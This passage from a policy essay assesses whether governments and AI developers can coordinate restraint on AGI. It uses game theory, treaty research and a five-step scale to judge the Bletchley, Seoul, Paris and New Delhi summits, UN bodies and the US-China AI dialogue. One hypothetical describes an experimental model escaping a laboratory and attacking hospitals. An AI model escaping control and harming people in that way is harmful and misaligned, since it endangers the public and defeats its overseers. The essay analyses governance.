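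This is persuasive if the four mean what they say, because people who fear catastrophe that much are probably in a stag hunt. But Grace's post is short and mostly questions, so it doesn't show how they would get investors, governments and less worried rivals to cooperate. Three of the four endorsed a slowdown five months after she published it, but no mutual pause had followed by early December. They may lack assurance that the others would pause too, or fear catastrophe less than they say. Their personal stakes may also matter. A commenter on the philosophy teacher's post noted that superintelligence might let a leader escape death from ageing, which would make winning worth far more to that person than to a country.

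### Legal form and depth

If AGI is closer to a prisoner's dilemma, restraint needs enforcement, and the legal form of an agreement becomes important. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, describe legal form along three dimensions:

- Obligation is the degree to which a rule legally binds the parties.
- Precision is how clearly the rule defines what they must or must not do.
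- Delegation is how much authority outsiders, such as a court, have to interpret and apply the rule and to settle disputes.

An agreement can be strong on one dimension and weak on another. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water was binding and quite precise, but it gave outsiders almost no authority. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, on European security, was moderately precise but explicitly not binding. American antitrust law is vague, but it has force because courts decide what it means. A binding promise not to release "unacceptably dangerous" AI would likewise depend on who decides what is unacceptable, and it would be weak if the developer decides.

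Abbott and his co-authors deliberately leave out how demanding a rule is and whether anyone obeys it. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) calls the first of these depth, and defines it as how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. The paper was a response to scholars who had found that states usually keep their treaties with little enforcement and concluded that enforcement matters little.

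Downs and his co-authors compare this to a school board member who attends fifteen concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75%, and fifteen in a district that has not. The orchestras make about the same number of mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless. But her own orchestras may have switched to easier music. States likewise choose which treaties to sign, and rarely spend years negotiating one they expect to break.

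It would be easy to make the same mistake with AI. Suppose ten developers each plan to use 300 units of computing power to train their next model. A legal cap of 500 would get perfect compliance and change nothing. If the cap were 200 and one developer cheated, compliance would fall to 90%, but the other nine would use a third less than they had planned. Someone who looked only at compliance would prefer the cap of 500. Compliance still matters, because one developer's cheating might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

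By this measure, some of the Cold War missile treaties that Amodei finds encouraging did little. Downs and his co-authors note that the first Strategic Arms Limitation agreement froze American and Soviet land-based missile launchers at roughly their existing number. The second allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50% to 70%. They describe the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s as the most ambitious arms agreement ever made and the one with the most compliance problems. American aircraft carriers limited to 33,000 tons were closer to 36,000, and a Japanese cruiser was 20% larger than announced. A few violations may therefore be a sign that an agreement was demanding.

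Deeper agreements also need stronger punishments. Downs and his co-authors model two countries with tariffs of 100%. Threatening two periods of retaliation can support a 5% cut, but even threatening permanent retaliation supports a cut of only about 37%. They acknowledge that their argument fails if prisoner's dilemmas are rarer than game theorists suppose. In a stag hunt, companies could hold back a lot without any penalty. A shallow AI agreement could therefore mean that nobody was willing to enforce more, or just that the parties had not yet built enough trust.

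### Who signs

An agreement can look effective because only parties that would have behaved well anyway sign it. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, von Stein (2005) examined a commitment by members of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) not to restrict payments for trade and similar transactions, using data on up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% in roughly the four years before they signed. The IMF had encouraged countries to lift their restrictions before signing, so signatories would have differed from other countries even if signing had no effect. After adjusting for this, von Stein concluded that the commitment had little effect of its own.

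Simmons and Hopkins (2005) reply in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* that a treaty can both screen and constrain. Governments that expect to comply are the ones that sign, but signing puts their reputation at risk, so they try harder to comply when it becomes difficult. If governments lifted restrictions before signing because they were preparing to join, that may also be an effect of the treaty.

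They also dispute the numbers. Simmons had earlier found that signing made restrictions up to 27 percentage points less likely, while von Stein's estimate was 13 points. By their calculation, correcting for who signs explains only about four points of the difference between the two estimates. When they compared signatories with similar countries that had not signed, they found an effect close to Simmons's original figure. Simmons was defending her own result, but even by von Stein's estimate the treaty had some effect.

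If an AI company promises to test its models after it has already hired a testing team, the promise is little evidence of restraint. Evidence is more useful when keeping the promise would mean giving up a launch or a large customer. If the company delays the launch while a similar company that made no promise goes ahead, the promise has probably constrained it.

An agreement can also be valuable for screening its signatories. In a stag hunt, each party wants to know who is willing to hold back, and a signature can be evidence of this if unwilling parties would find it too difficult to sign. Simmons and Hopkins think treaties work partly in this way, because a government has to assemble political support before it ratifies one. A declaration that requires nothing of its signatories is much weaker evidence.

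### A five-step scale

The scale below ranks agreements by what the parties undertake to do. The last column gives evidence that an agreement changed someone's behaviour.

| Step | What the parties do | Evidence that it changed something |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Shared words | Agree publicly on a danger or an aim | A party accepts a position it used to reject, then acts on it |
| 2. Shared information | Tell one another about capabilities, incidents or plans | A party reveals something it would rather have kept secret |
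| 3. Shared testing | Test models together or accept one another's tests | A developer opens a model to testing that it would otherwise have refused |
| 4. Promised conditional restraint | Promise to delay or stop if a stated condition arises | The condition arises and the party delays at some cost to itself |
| 5. Enforced limit | Accept a legal cap that somebody else can enforce | A developer gives up or postpones a system it would have built |

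Steps 1 to 3 involve no restraint, but they may still provide the assurance that a stag hunt requires. Mengesha thinks transparency without legal commitment might substantially improve coordination, and he proposes that companies file plans for particular emergencies. In a prisoner's dilemma, sharing those plans would not change any company's best choice.

Coordination to restrain begins at step 4, when several parties give up something significant to keep such a promise because they expect the others to keep it too. Claim B, that governments will not agree on binding limits in time, concerns step 5. If the leading developers kept a promise of this kind, it would therefore be evidence against coordination pessimism but not against claim B. At both steps, an assessment also has to consider how strict the commitment is and who takes part, since a strict cap on two developers may achieve little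 if three others are just as advanced.

### Hard cases

Suppose the United States and China ratify a treaty capping training runs at 900 units of computing power, when the largest run so far used 100 and nobody plans more than 300. The treaty is precise and binding, and inspectors enforce it. It belongs at step 5 and contradicts claim B as worded, but it has no depth, so it should hardly change a pessimist's mind. But if developers triple their largest run every year, they will reach the cap after two years, and any further growth will depend on whether the two countries still enforce it. Anyone judging such a treaty therefore has to reassess its depth as developers' plans grow.

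Every leading developer might stop at about the same level of capability without signing anything. Abbott and his co-authors place balances of power and spheres of influence near the bottom of their ranking of legal form, although states observed rules of practice in both. An unwritten pause would rank equally low, but it would still be coordination to restrain if each developer stayed stopped because the others did. It would belong at step 4 because the restraint is conditional. If each had stopped out of its own fear and would stay stopped even after a rival resumed, Keohane would call it harmony. People might be equally safe either way, but harmony would not show that the developers could restrain one another. Observers might be unable to tell the difference until a developer resumed. An unwritten pause is also fragile, because nobody has agreed what would break it, and one developer could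 mistake another's routine upgrade for a return to racing.

A slowdown with a commercial cause is harder to judge. Suppose the leading companies promise restraint and then release their next models six months late, but a chip shortage explains four of those months. The promise then accounts for at most two months of the delay. Downs and his co-authors faced a similar problem with later arms treaties, one of which cut American and Soviet warheads by 40%. The Soviet Union then collapsed, so nobody knows how many weapons it would have built without the treaty. With AI, researchers could look for a company that had plenty of chips and slowed down anyway, or check whether everyone sped up when the shortage ended. A company that cannot afford its next model also gives up nothing by agreeing to wait, but it shows restraint if it keeps waiting once it has the money.

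## Judge the government summits

No government text on AI has restrained a developer so far. Nobody has identified a model that a company cancelled, weakened or postponed because of a summit declaration, and a company could have released everything it wanted without contradicting any declaration. The texts are still worth reading because some governments promised more than others, and who signed what gives some idea of whether a stronger agreement is possible.

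### Bletchley

Britain published the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November 2023, the first day of the summit. James and Suleiman (2023), in *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI*, count the United States and China among the 28 countries that signed. Ritchie and his co-authors count 27, probably because they leave out Britain. The signatories agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or by accident.

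The wording about companies is much weaker. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, governments "affirm" that frontier developers have "a particularly strong responsibility" for the safety of their systems, but this affirmation creates no new responsibility. The governments also "encourage" developers to be open about how they plan to measure and limit dangerous capabilities, particularly to prevent misuse and "issues of control". If a company ignored this encouragement, neither the company nor its government would break a promise, because no company had signed and the government had promised only to encourage.

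Signing the declaration required states to change very little. They agreed to work together on a scientific understanding of the risks, to develop their own policies, and to meet again. China could have doubled its spending on AGI the next day without breaking any of these commitments, so the declaration belongs at step 1, shared words. It's also hard to find a signatory that had to reverse its position, and Keohane would probably call most of this harmony. The White House had already collected voluntary safety promises from American companies that July, and China's rules on generative AI had taken effect in August.

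Still, the declaration is evidence against claim A, that governments would not take the danger seriously in time. By signing it, two governments whose companies lead the field acknowledged that a catastrophe was possible. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) also records agreement on the need for joint action on frontier safety.

On the second day a smaller group discussed testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the European Union and most of the leading Western developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Twenty-eight countries had been willing to describe the danger, but only ten joined this discussion. China, the main rival of the United States, where most of the models are built, was absent. The participants "recognised the importance" of bringing governments and developers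 together to work on testing. Shared testing is step 3 on the scale, but recognising its importance is only step 1.

### Seoul

The next summit, in May 2024, produced more documents and more detail. Ten countries and the European Union signed the Seoul Declaration, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 10 nations and EU recommit to safe inclusive AI*. In the UK government's published text, the signatories "support" efforts to create safety institutes, "strive to promote" cooperation on research, and "note" the safety commitments companies made there. Noting those commitments doesn't oblige the companies to keep them. A country that already had an institute, or planned one, could sign without changing anything.

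In an annex on research, the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024), the same ten countries and the EU affirmed the importance of coordinating AI safety science on the basis of "openness, transparency, and reciprocity". Reciprocity would matter if one institute had to share information to get information from another, but the governments did not specify what anyone had to share.

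The most promising text from the AI Seoul Summit was the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), issued on the second day. It lists 27 countries and the EU. China, Brazil and Ireland had backed the Bletchley Declaration but are not on the list, while Mexico and New Zealand are new. So China signed none of the government texts from Seoul.

Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines* reports that the ministers promised to identify thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be unacceptable without safeguards. They also said they would develop safety tests that work across borders. Step 4 requires a stated condition and a promise to delay or stop any model that meets it, and a threshold supplies only the condition. If the ministers had agreed, for example, that no model should be able to guide an untrained person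 through making a pandemic virus, they would still have needed to promise to delay or stop any model that could. They made no such promise at Seoul.

The Seoul ministers did not finish the first half of their task either. Neither the Paris statement of 2025 nor the New Delhi Declaration of 2026 contains shared thresholds. No government had to announce that it was abandoning the idea, because nobody had set a penalty for failing to deliver. This failure is a better guide to the strength of the Seoul texts than their wording, because the ministers had chosen the task themselves and finishing it would not have required any company to give up a product.

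In criticism quoted by Computer Weekly, evaluators also said that current testing practices, which depend on a company's consent, suited companies better than the public or regulators. They said commercial incentives led large companies to concentrate on performance and on safety problems that might embarrass them, which may not be the ones that would most harm society. If that is right, governments could reach step 3 and still learn little about loss of control.

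### New Delhi

More than eighty states and international organisations endorsed the New Delhi Declaration in February 2026. The United States and China both endorsed it, although the US had declined to sign in Paris a year earlier. Most of the text is about spreading the benefits of AI through access to computing power, training for workers, scientific research and energy efficiency. The signatories took note of several voluntary initiatives for these purposes. On safety, they relied mainly on voluntary, industry-led measures.

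A country could carry out everything in the declaration and still build AGI as fast as possible. Following it might even speed up that work a little, since wider access to computing power helps more people develop AI.

| Text | Who agreed | Typical verbs | What a signatory had to do differently | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | Affirm, encourage | Meet again and work on a shared understanding | 1 |
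| Bletchley testing statement, 2023 | Ten countries, the EU and leading companies, without China | Recognise | Discuss testing with developers | 1, with a view to 3 |
| Seoul Declaration, 2024 | Ten countries and the EU, without China | Support, strive, note | Almost nothing if it already planned an institute | 1, with a view to 3 |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, without China | Affirm, commit to develop | Help to define unacceptable risks | 1, with a view to 4 |
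| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | More than eighty states and organisations, including the US and China | Recognise, take note | Nothing that affects frontier development | 1 |

### The case for the summits

In February 2025, Velasco, Martinet and their co-authors argued for the summit series. They credit it with the Bletchley Declaration, the companies' commitments and an international scientific report, and they think its format and regular schedule made these possible. A summit gives a government a date by which it needs something to announce. It also brings companies and heads of government together in front of the press, where a refusal is embarrassing. Frontier AI had no such regular meeting before 2023.

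Apart from the companies' promises, the summits' most substantial product is the International AI Safety Report. Governments commissioned it at Bletchley, and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, chairs it. An interim version came out before the Seoul summit, the first full edition in January 2025, and the second in February 2026. Around a hundred experts contributed to each full edition, with advisers nominated by some thirty countries, including China. The report assesses the evidence and leaves policy to governments. The first full edition described an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that waits for firm proof of a danger may be unprepared when it arrives, but one that acts early may impose measures that prove useless.

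A report like this could lead to restraint by changing what leaders believe. In the philosophy teacher's example, the race becomes a stag hunt above a 10% chance of losing control, so evidence that raised both governments' estimates from 5% to 20% would do more than any number of declarations. But the experts who contributed to the report disagree widely about loss of control and did not settle on a probability. The report belongs at step 2, shared information, though it draws on published research, so no government has to reveal a secret.

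Velasco and colleagues published the Oxford argument on 3 February 2025, a week before the Paris summit, so all the achievements they list come from the first two meetings. They warned that the series was competing with a growing number of other summits and that relations between governments were changing. They recommended settling the arrangements for hosting, a secretariat, the choice of participants, the agenda and the frequency of meetings. Bengio, one of the thirty authors, chaired the report they praise. The praise may still be right, and several Chinese scholars signed the same recommendations, but a sceptic would want an assessment from someone less involved.

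The summits have also become less frequent. Six months passed between Bletchley and Seoul, nine between Seoul and Paris, and a year between Paris and New Delhi. Annual meetings are normal in diplomacy, but frontier developers can release several models in a year.

### Did wider attendance make the texts weaker?

The main criticism of the summits is that organisers gained signatures by asking for less. This is to be expected when every participant has to agree. Suppose one government would accept a twelve-month delay to new models, a second would accept six months, and a third would accept none. A text that all three can sign contains no delay. If the organisers drop the third government, the other two can agree on six months. But if a leading developer is based in the third country, the agreement may have little effect on when AGI arrives.

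The record partly fits. Ministers at Seoul made the most specific promise of the series, and China did not join it. The New Delhi text has the most signatories and little about catastrophe. But the Bletchley declaration doesn't fit. China and the United States signed both it and the New Delhi text, yet the Bletchley declaration is much franker about the danger. The fifty or so additional signatories at New Delhi can't explain the whole difference, since few of them have frontier developers to protect.

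A change in what the hosts and the United States wanted seems a better explanation. Britain called its meeting the AI Safety Summit, France chose the word "Action", and India chose "Impact" and made economic development its priority. The American government that took office in January 2025 was also far more hostile to international rules than the previous one. There are too few texts to separate these causes properly. A pessimist could fairly say that the cause doesn't matter, because an agreement that weakens when one government changes its mind would not have restrained anyone anyway.

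Wide attendance may have one use. Claim C is that outsiders would build AGI even if the major powers held back, and a limit would eventually have to cover those outsiders too. A forum that already includes eighty governments might make that easier. For now, though, a serious limit that only the United States and China accepted would cover most of the world's leading developers.

### The United Nations

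The UN has the widest membership of all, and in August 2025 its General Assembly created two bodies for AI. One is an independent scientific panel of forty experts, who write an annual summary of the evidence but do not tell governments what to do. The other is a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in which governments and others discuss policy. The Assembly scheduled the Dialogue's first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and its second for New York in 2027. It excluded military AI from both bodies' work.

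The panel resembles the International AI Safety Report, which came out of Bletchley, and belongs at step 2 for the same reasons. The Dialogue is at step 1. The General Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, so the panel has more formal standing than the report. But the United States, whose companies lead the field, voted against.

The Security Council held a briefing on AI in September 2026. It is the only body discussed here that can make decisions legally binding on every UN member, so in principle it could order a limit at step 5. But at a briefing, members only hear from experts and officials and state their positions, which creates no new duties. The United States and China each have a veto, so the Council could not force either to accept a limit.

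The two governments also disagree about where such decisions should be made. Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry said on 28 September that it was ready to continue talking to the United States about AI and that the UN should have a central role in governing it. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in November that he opposed global regulation that could constrain AI. Direct talks between the two governments are therefore the most likely route to any limit in the near future.

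### What Trump and Xi agreed in Washington

These talks began before the September summit. To Vima, a Greek newspaper, reports that Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to talk about AI safety protocols. Negotiators then discussed AI during trade consultations, and Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described their exchanges on 21 September as candid and constructive.

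Reports conflict on what followed in Washington. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) says that Trump and Xi finished without a formal AI agreement, though American officials had announced plans for an incident line before the meeting. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi end summit with tea, tour of US archives* (2026) also found little sign of progress. Other reports describe a new dialogue and a hotline.

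The explanation is mostly that the early writers judged the summit before either government published what it had agreed. Kelly and her co-authors posted their article on the afternoon of 25 September, and AsiaOne posted its article at 10:09 p.m. Washington time. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) appeared at 11:29 p.m., and the Chinese State Council confirmed the agreement the next day.

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' official accounts, which match closely. Both said they had established a dialogue to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, and had agreed to establish a channel for communicating about incidents. Neither account includes a limit, a required test or a promise to slow down. The people who reported a breakthrough and those who reported very little were therefore both partly right, because the agreement was formal but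 modest.

The White House said the next exchange would occur "by November 2026", while the Chinese version reads "in November 2026". The word "next" implies that both sides counted an earlier exchange, perhaps the one during the trade talks.

### Did the November exchange happen?

There is no public confirmation that the new dialogue met in November. The two presidents did discuss AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the governments may count that conversation as the exchange.

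Chinese officials said little before the first meeting. On 8 October a reporter asked the foreign ministry when it would be held and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman suggested asking the department responsible, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*. A month later Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said in a speech that work on the dialogue had begun and that the governments were setting up the channel, according to Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026). *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the Shenzhen meeting to advance the dialogue. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the talks as due.

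Guangming Online's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting, has one sentence on AI risk, in which Xi said the countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against security risks and keep AI under human control. Trump called for more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence". The account does not mention any meeting of the dialogue.

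BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails", but nothing in the Chinese account supports that phrase. The only specific commitment Bessent described afterwards was to keep people involved in military decisions. It extends a November 2024 understanding between President Joe Biden and Xi that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The commitment has little depth, since Bessent said it had nothing to do with competition over AI, according to AsiaOne.

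By early December, more than six months after Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to talk about AI safety, no session of the dialogue between their governments had been confirmed, and their incident channel may not be working yet. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, and that could change this.

### What an incident channel can do

The channel would reach step 2 once it works. Bessent wants each side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its models. EconoTimes points out that the governments have not said who will staff it or what should happen after a warning.

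If an experimental Chinese model escaped from a laboratory's computers and started attacking American hospitals, American officials might take it for a deliberate attack and retaliate. A channel between the two governments would let Chinese officials explain what had happened and share what they knew about stopping the model. But China would have to admit that it had lost control of a system and reveal something about its capabilities, perhaps within hours, to a rival that might exploit the information. A warning that a government would have preferred not to give would therefore be evidence that the channel had changed its behaviour.

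Even then the Chinese laboratory could repair the model and carry on. A channel like this lowers the risk that an AI accident causes a war, just as the Cold War hotline lowered the risk of accidental nuclear war while both sides kept building missiles. It would contribute to restraint only if, through repeated use, each government learned enough about the other's work to trust a promise to slow down. The planned exchange of testing methods might help, although *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue carries no commitment to slow development.

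### Why chip controls do not count

One government measure, the US limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, may well have slowed some developers. The Commerce Department tightened those limits three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, including those on chips that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said the best chip China could buy under licence was Nvidia's second-tier H200, and that Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind.

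If Chinese developers train smaller models as a result, or train them later, that is restraint but not coordination, because one government is holding back its rival's developers while urging its own to stay ahead. Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Controls like these may also make coordination harder. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) quotes analysts who think the new curbs will test the improvement in relations, and Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes the quarrel over chips as unresolved. But a country that controls the supply of chips could offer them in exchange for a limit, if it wanted one. Neither government has proposed such a trade in the published statements from Washington or Shenzhen.

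The summits may also have had an effect through the companies. At Seoul, governments gave developers a deadline and an audience for their own safety promises, and some developers might not have made those promises otherwise. This would count as restraint only if a company gave up or postponed something to keep its promise.

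## Read the Paris summit both ways

The United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration at the Paris summit in February 2025. The declaration had no legal force and did not ask anyone to restrain AI development, and some of the strongest supporters of restraint wanted governments to reject it. The refusals are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that international cooperation on AI safety had collapsed, although many people who feared AGI drew that conclusion. France's omissions from the text and US Vice President JD Vance's remarks about restricting AI are better evidence for pessimism.

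### From safety to action

France held the summit on 10 and 11 February, with India as co-chair, and named it the AI Action Summit. Ministers at Seoul had already used that name in May 2024, more than five months before the American election, so Trump's return to office does not explain it. *Leaked*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, includes the passage where they used it.

The summit was also far bigger than the earlier ones. *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, puts attendance at more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries, while Britain had capped Bletchley at 100 people from about 30 countries. The main themes were investment, culture, the environment and wider access to AI. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI. European companies and investors had already pledged €150 billion, and Ursula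 von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, added €50 billion.

Safety became a side topic at the Paris summit. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, writes in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that participants hastily arranged talks on companies' safety frameworks in hotels around the city, while discussion of the International AI Safety Report took place in a back room. The summit's chief organiser, Anne Bouverot, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction", according to Transformer. Banners in the main hall read "AI Science, not Science Fiction", according to Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet in RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*.

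Before the summit, *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, by Dennis, Clifford and colleagues, set three goals by which to judge it. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, published the piece on its website in January 2025.

| Goal set in January 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Secure the future of the summit series | India hosted a fourth summit a year later, but some European officials told CSIS they might ask for no more |
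| Engage the US and China at a senior level and renew their commitments | Vance attended and China signed, but the US did not |
| Report progress on earlier safety promises and set new targets | The official programme left out the companies' follow-up, and the statement set no safety targets |

By this standard the summit mostly failed. The goals reflect what a group of safety researchers wanted, and France had other aims, but the researchers set their goals before seeing the result.

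### What the statement contained

The full title is the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet. The copy on the Canadian Prime Minister's website lists six priorities: wider access to AI, trustworthy AI, innovation without market concentration, good effects on jobs, sustainability, and international cooperation. The practical measures are a platform for public interest AI, an observatory to study AI's energy use, and a network of observatories to study its effect on work.

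In a short passage on safety, the signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits, "noted" the voluntary commitments made there, and promised to keep addressing risks to "information integrity". They did not mention loss of control or catastrophic misuse. They also left out the risk thresholds that the Seoul ministers had wanted to propose before Paris, and set no new date for them. The statement belongs at step 1 of the scale, and its wording is much weaker than Bletchley's.

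Leaders did not water down the text during the summit. Transformer obtained a draft dated 30 January, and its article *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* found the final version identical. EU member states had unanimously approved the text by 6 February, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025). So the governments that arrived on 10 February could only accept or reject it.

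The Canadian copy lists 58 states, the European Union and the African Union Commission. Other counts run as high as the 64 signatories given in *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), perhaps because some signed late. China signed. The Canadian list includes 22 of the 28 countries that had backed the Bletchley Declaration. The six missing are the United States, Britain, Israel, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and the Philippines, as the forecaster Peter Wildeford pointed out in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*.

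### Two refusals

The American government declined to give its reasons for not signing, according to the Law Gazette. CSIS reports that the government disliked the emphasis on multilateral institutions and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a report in The Times that American officials had wanted no mention of existential risk, the environmental impact of AI or the United Nations. The final text leaves out existential risk but mentions the UN and the environment several times. Existential risk was already missing from the draft ten days after Trump took office, so France may have removed it to please the Americans or may never have planned to include it.

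Vance's speech is the best public guide to what the administration thought. He told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety (Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025)). He argued that restricting AI now would unfairly help established companies and paralyse one of the most promising technologies in generations. He also objected that European rules on online content and privacy burdened American companies, and said that AI must stay free of "ideological bias". He did want foreign partners, provided that international rules fostered the creation of AI rather than strangling it.

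Britain gave nearly the opposite explanation. A government spokesman said the declaration lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not properly address harder questions about national security. Downing Street denied following Washington. *AI communique did not reflect UK's stance on 'opportunity and security'* (The Independent, 2025) quotes a spokesman as saying, "This isn't about the US." Five months later, a minister repeated the explanation in a letter to a member of the House of Lords (Twycross, 2025). She added that Britain had signed separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity, and still intended to introduce a law on AI.

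Not everyone believed this. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said it was hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with (BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*). Ó hÉigeartaigh thought Britain simply wanted to avoid annoying the Americans. Campos and Touzet more generously suggested that the refusal might show Britain was willing to defend what it had started at Bletchley.

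A note at the top of the statement limits it to civil uses of AI, "in line with the approach of previous Summits" (Digital Watch's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025)), so Britain had accepted the same limit before. This makes the British position a little harder to judge. But a terrorist who uses a commercial chatbot to plan an attack is a national security problem, not a military one, and the Bletchley signatories had discussed that kind of misuse. Britain could reasonably complain that Paris left it out. The complaint would be easier to believe if Twycross's letter had named wording that Britain asked for, but it names none.

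### What participants thought

Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the safety report, said scientific evidence showed that major risks would arrive soon enough that leaders should take them much more seriously, and that the summit had "missed this opportunity" (Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025)). Computer scientist Stuart Russell had already called the leaked draft's omission of catastrophic risk "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude", according to Transformer.

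Dario Amodei also called the summit a missed opportunity, in a statement that Anthropic published. The first of his three demands was that democracies should keep their lead in AI, partly by controlling the supply of chips. He also wanted governments to make companies' safety plans transparent, help measure dangerous capabilities, and prepare for economic upheaval. Governments could have done all of this without slowing Anthropic down, yet people often quote the statement as if he had wanted restraint and governments had refused it. He would ask for a slowdown in September 2026, but he did not in February 2025, even though he expected extremely capable systems possibly by 2026 or 2027.

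Others were more content. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the discussions really useful and spoke of embracing AI's opportunities while reducing its risks. Rebecca Finlay, who runs the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies and campaigners together, told Axios that the right people were having the right conversations, even if the official results were thin. In *Expert Comment*, the Oxford academics Tasioulas, Cofone and Green welcomed the shift away from talk of existential threats, which they saw as governments turning to the serious issues.

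Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, said on a panel with Bengio that relations between the United States and China were worsening just as the science was advancing, and that this hurt efforts to manage the risks (Silicon UK's *International Tensions Surface At Paris AI Summit*). China's signature did little to ease those tensions, since the United States had not signed the same text.

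### The pessimist reading

Pessimists argue from three premises that governments will not accept a binding limit, which would require them to give up far more than a declaration does and would have to last for years.

- Governments cooperated on AI safety only while it was cheap.
- A change of government reversed that cooperation about fifteen months after Bletchley.
- The country with the leading developers rejected even a text without obligations.

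The summit is poor evidence that governments stop cooperating when cooperation demands more of them, because Paris demanded little more. The United States could have signed without giving up any computing power or accepting any delay. The abandoned thresholds are a better example. Agreeing on them would have meant telling companies which capabilities were unacceptable while France, the host, wanted those companies to invest. France had something to lose by raising the subject and didn't raise it. But officials may have dropped the work because they had lost interest or run out of time, so this is only moderate support for the premise.

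The change of American government explains only part of what happened in Paris. The Biden administration signed the Bletchley Declaration, and Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI within weeks of taking office. But Macron was president of France both when it signed the declaration and when it hosted a summit that ignored most of it. The summit's new name was also chosen before the American election, and the European Commission retreated too, withdrawing a planned law on liability for harm caused by AI. This is worse for optimists than a change of mind by one government, which the next election could reverse.

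Changes of government are still a serious problem for any agreement that has to last. If a pause must hold for five years, and each year there is a one-in-five chance that a new leader in some essential country abandons it, the pause has only about a one-in-three chance of surviving. A treaty with penalties would lower the yearly risk, but a declaration would hardly change it. A government that leaves can rejoin later, but any dangerous model built in the meantime will still exist.

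The third premise, that a government that won't sign an undemanding text won't sign a demanding one, holds only if the demanding text would contain everything the government disliked in the easy one. The reported American objections were largely to language on diversity, the environment and the UN, and a treaty on dangerous AI capabilities could leave all of that out. Even Ó hÉigeartaigh, whose account of Paris is among the gloomiest, thought that cooperation limited to the security risks of the most advanced models would threaten Vance's agenda less than broad rules on AI, and would be easier for the Americans to accept.

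Vance's speech is better evidence for pessimists than the unsigned declaration, because it bears directly on restraint. He opposed restricting AI development in general, for reasons that no redrafting of the declaration would remove. *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes him warning against holding back on things that "could be conceived as dangerous, like AI". A government that thinks like this is in a prisoner's dilemma, so assurance from China would not change its choice. The speech is not conclusive, since leaders can exaggerate for effect or change their minds.

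### The opposite reading

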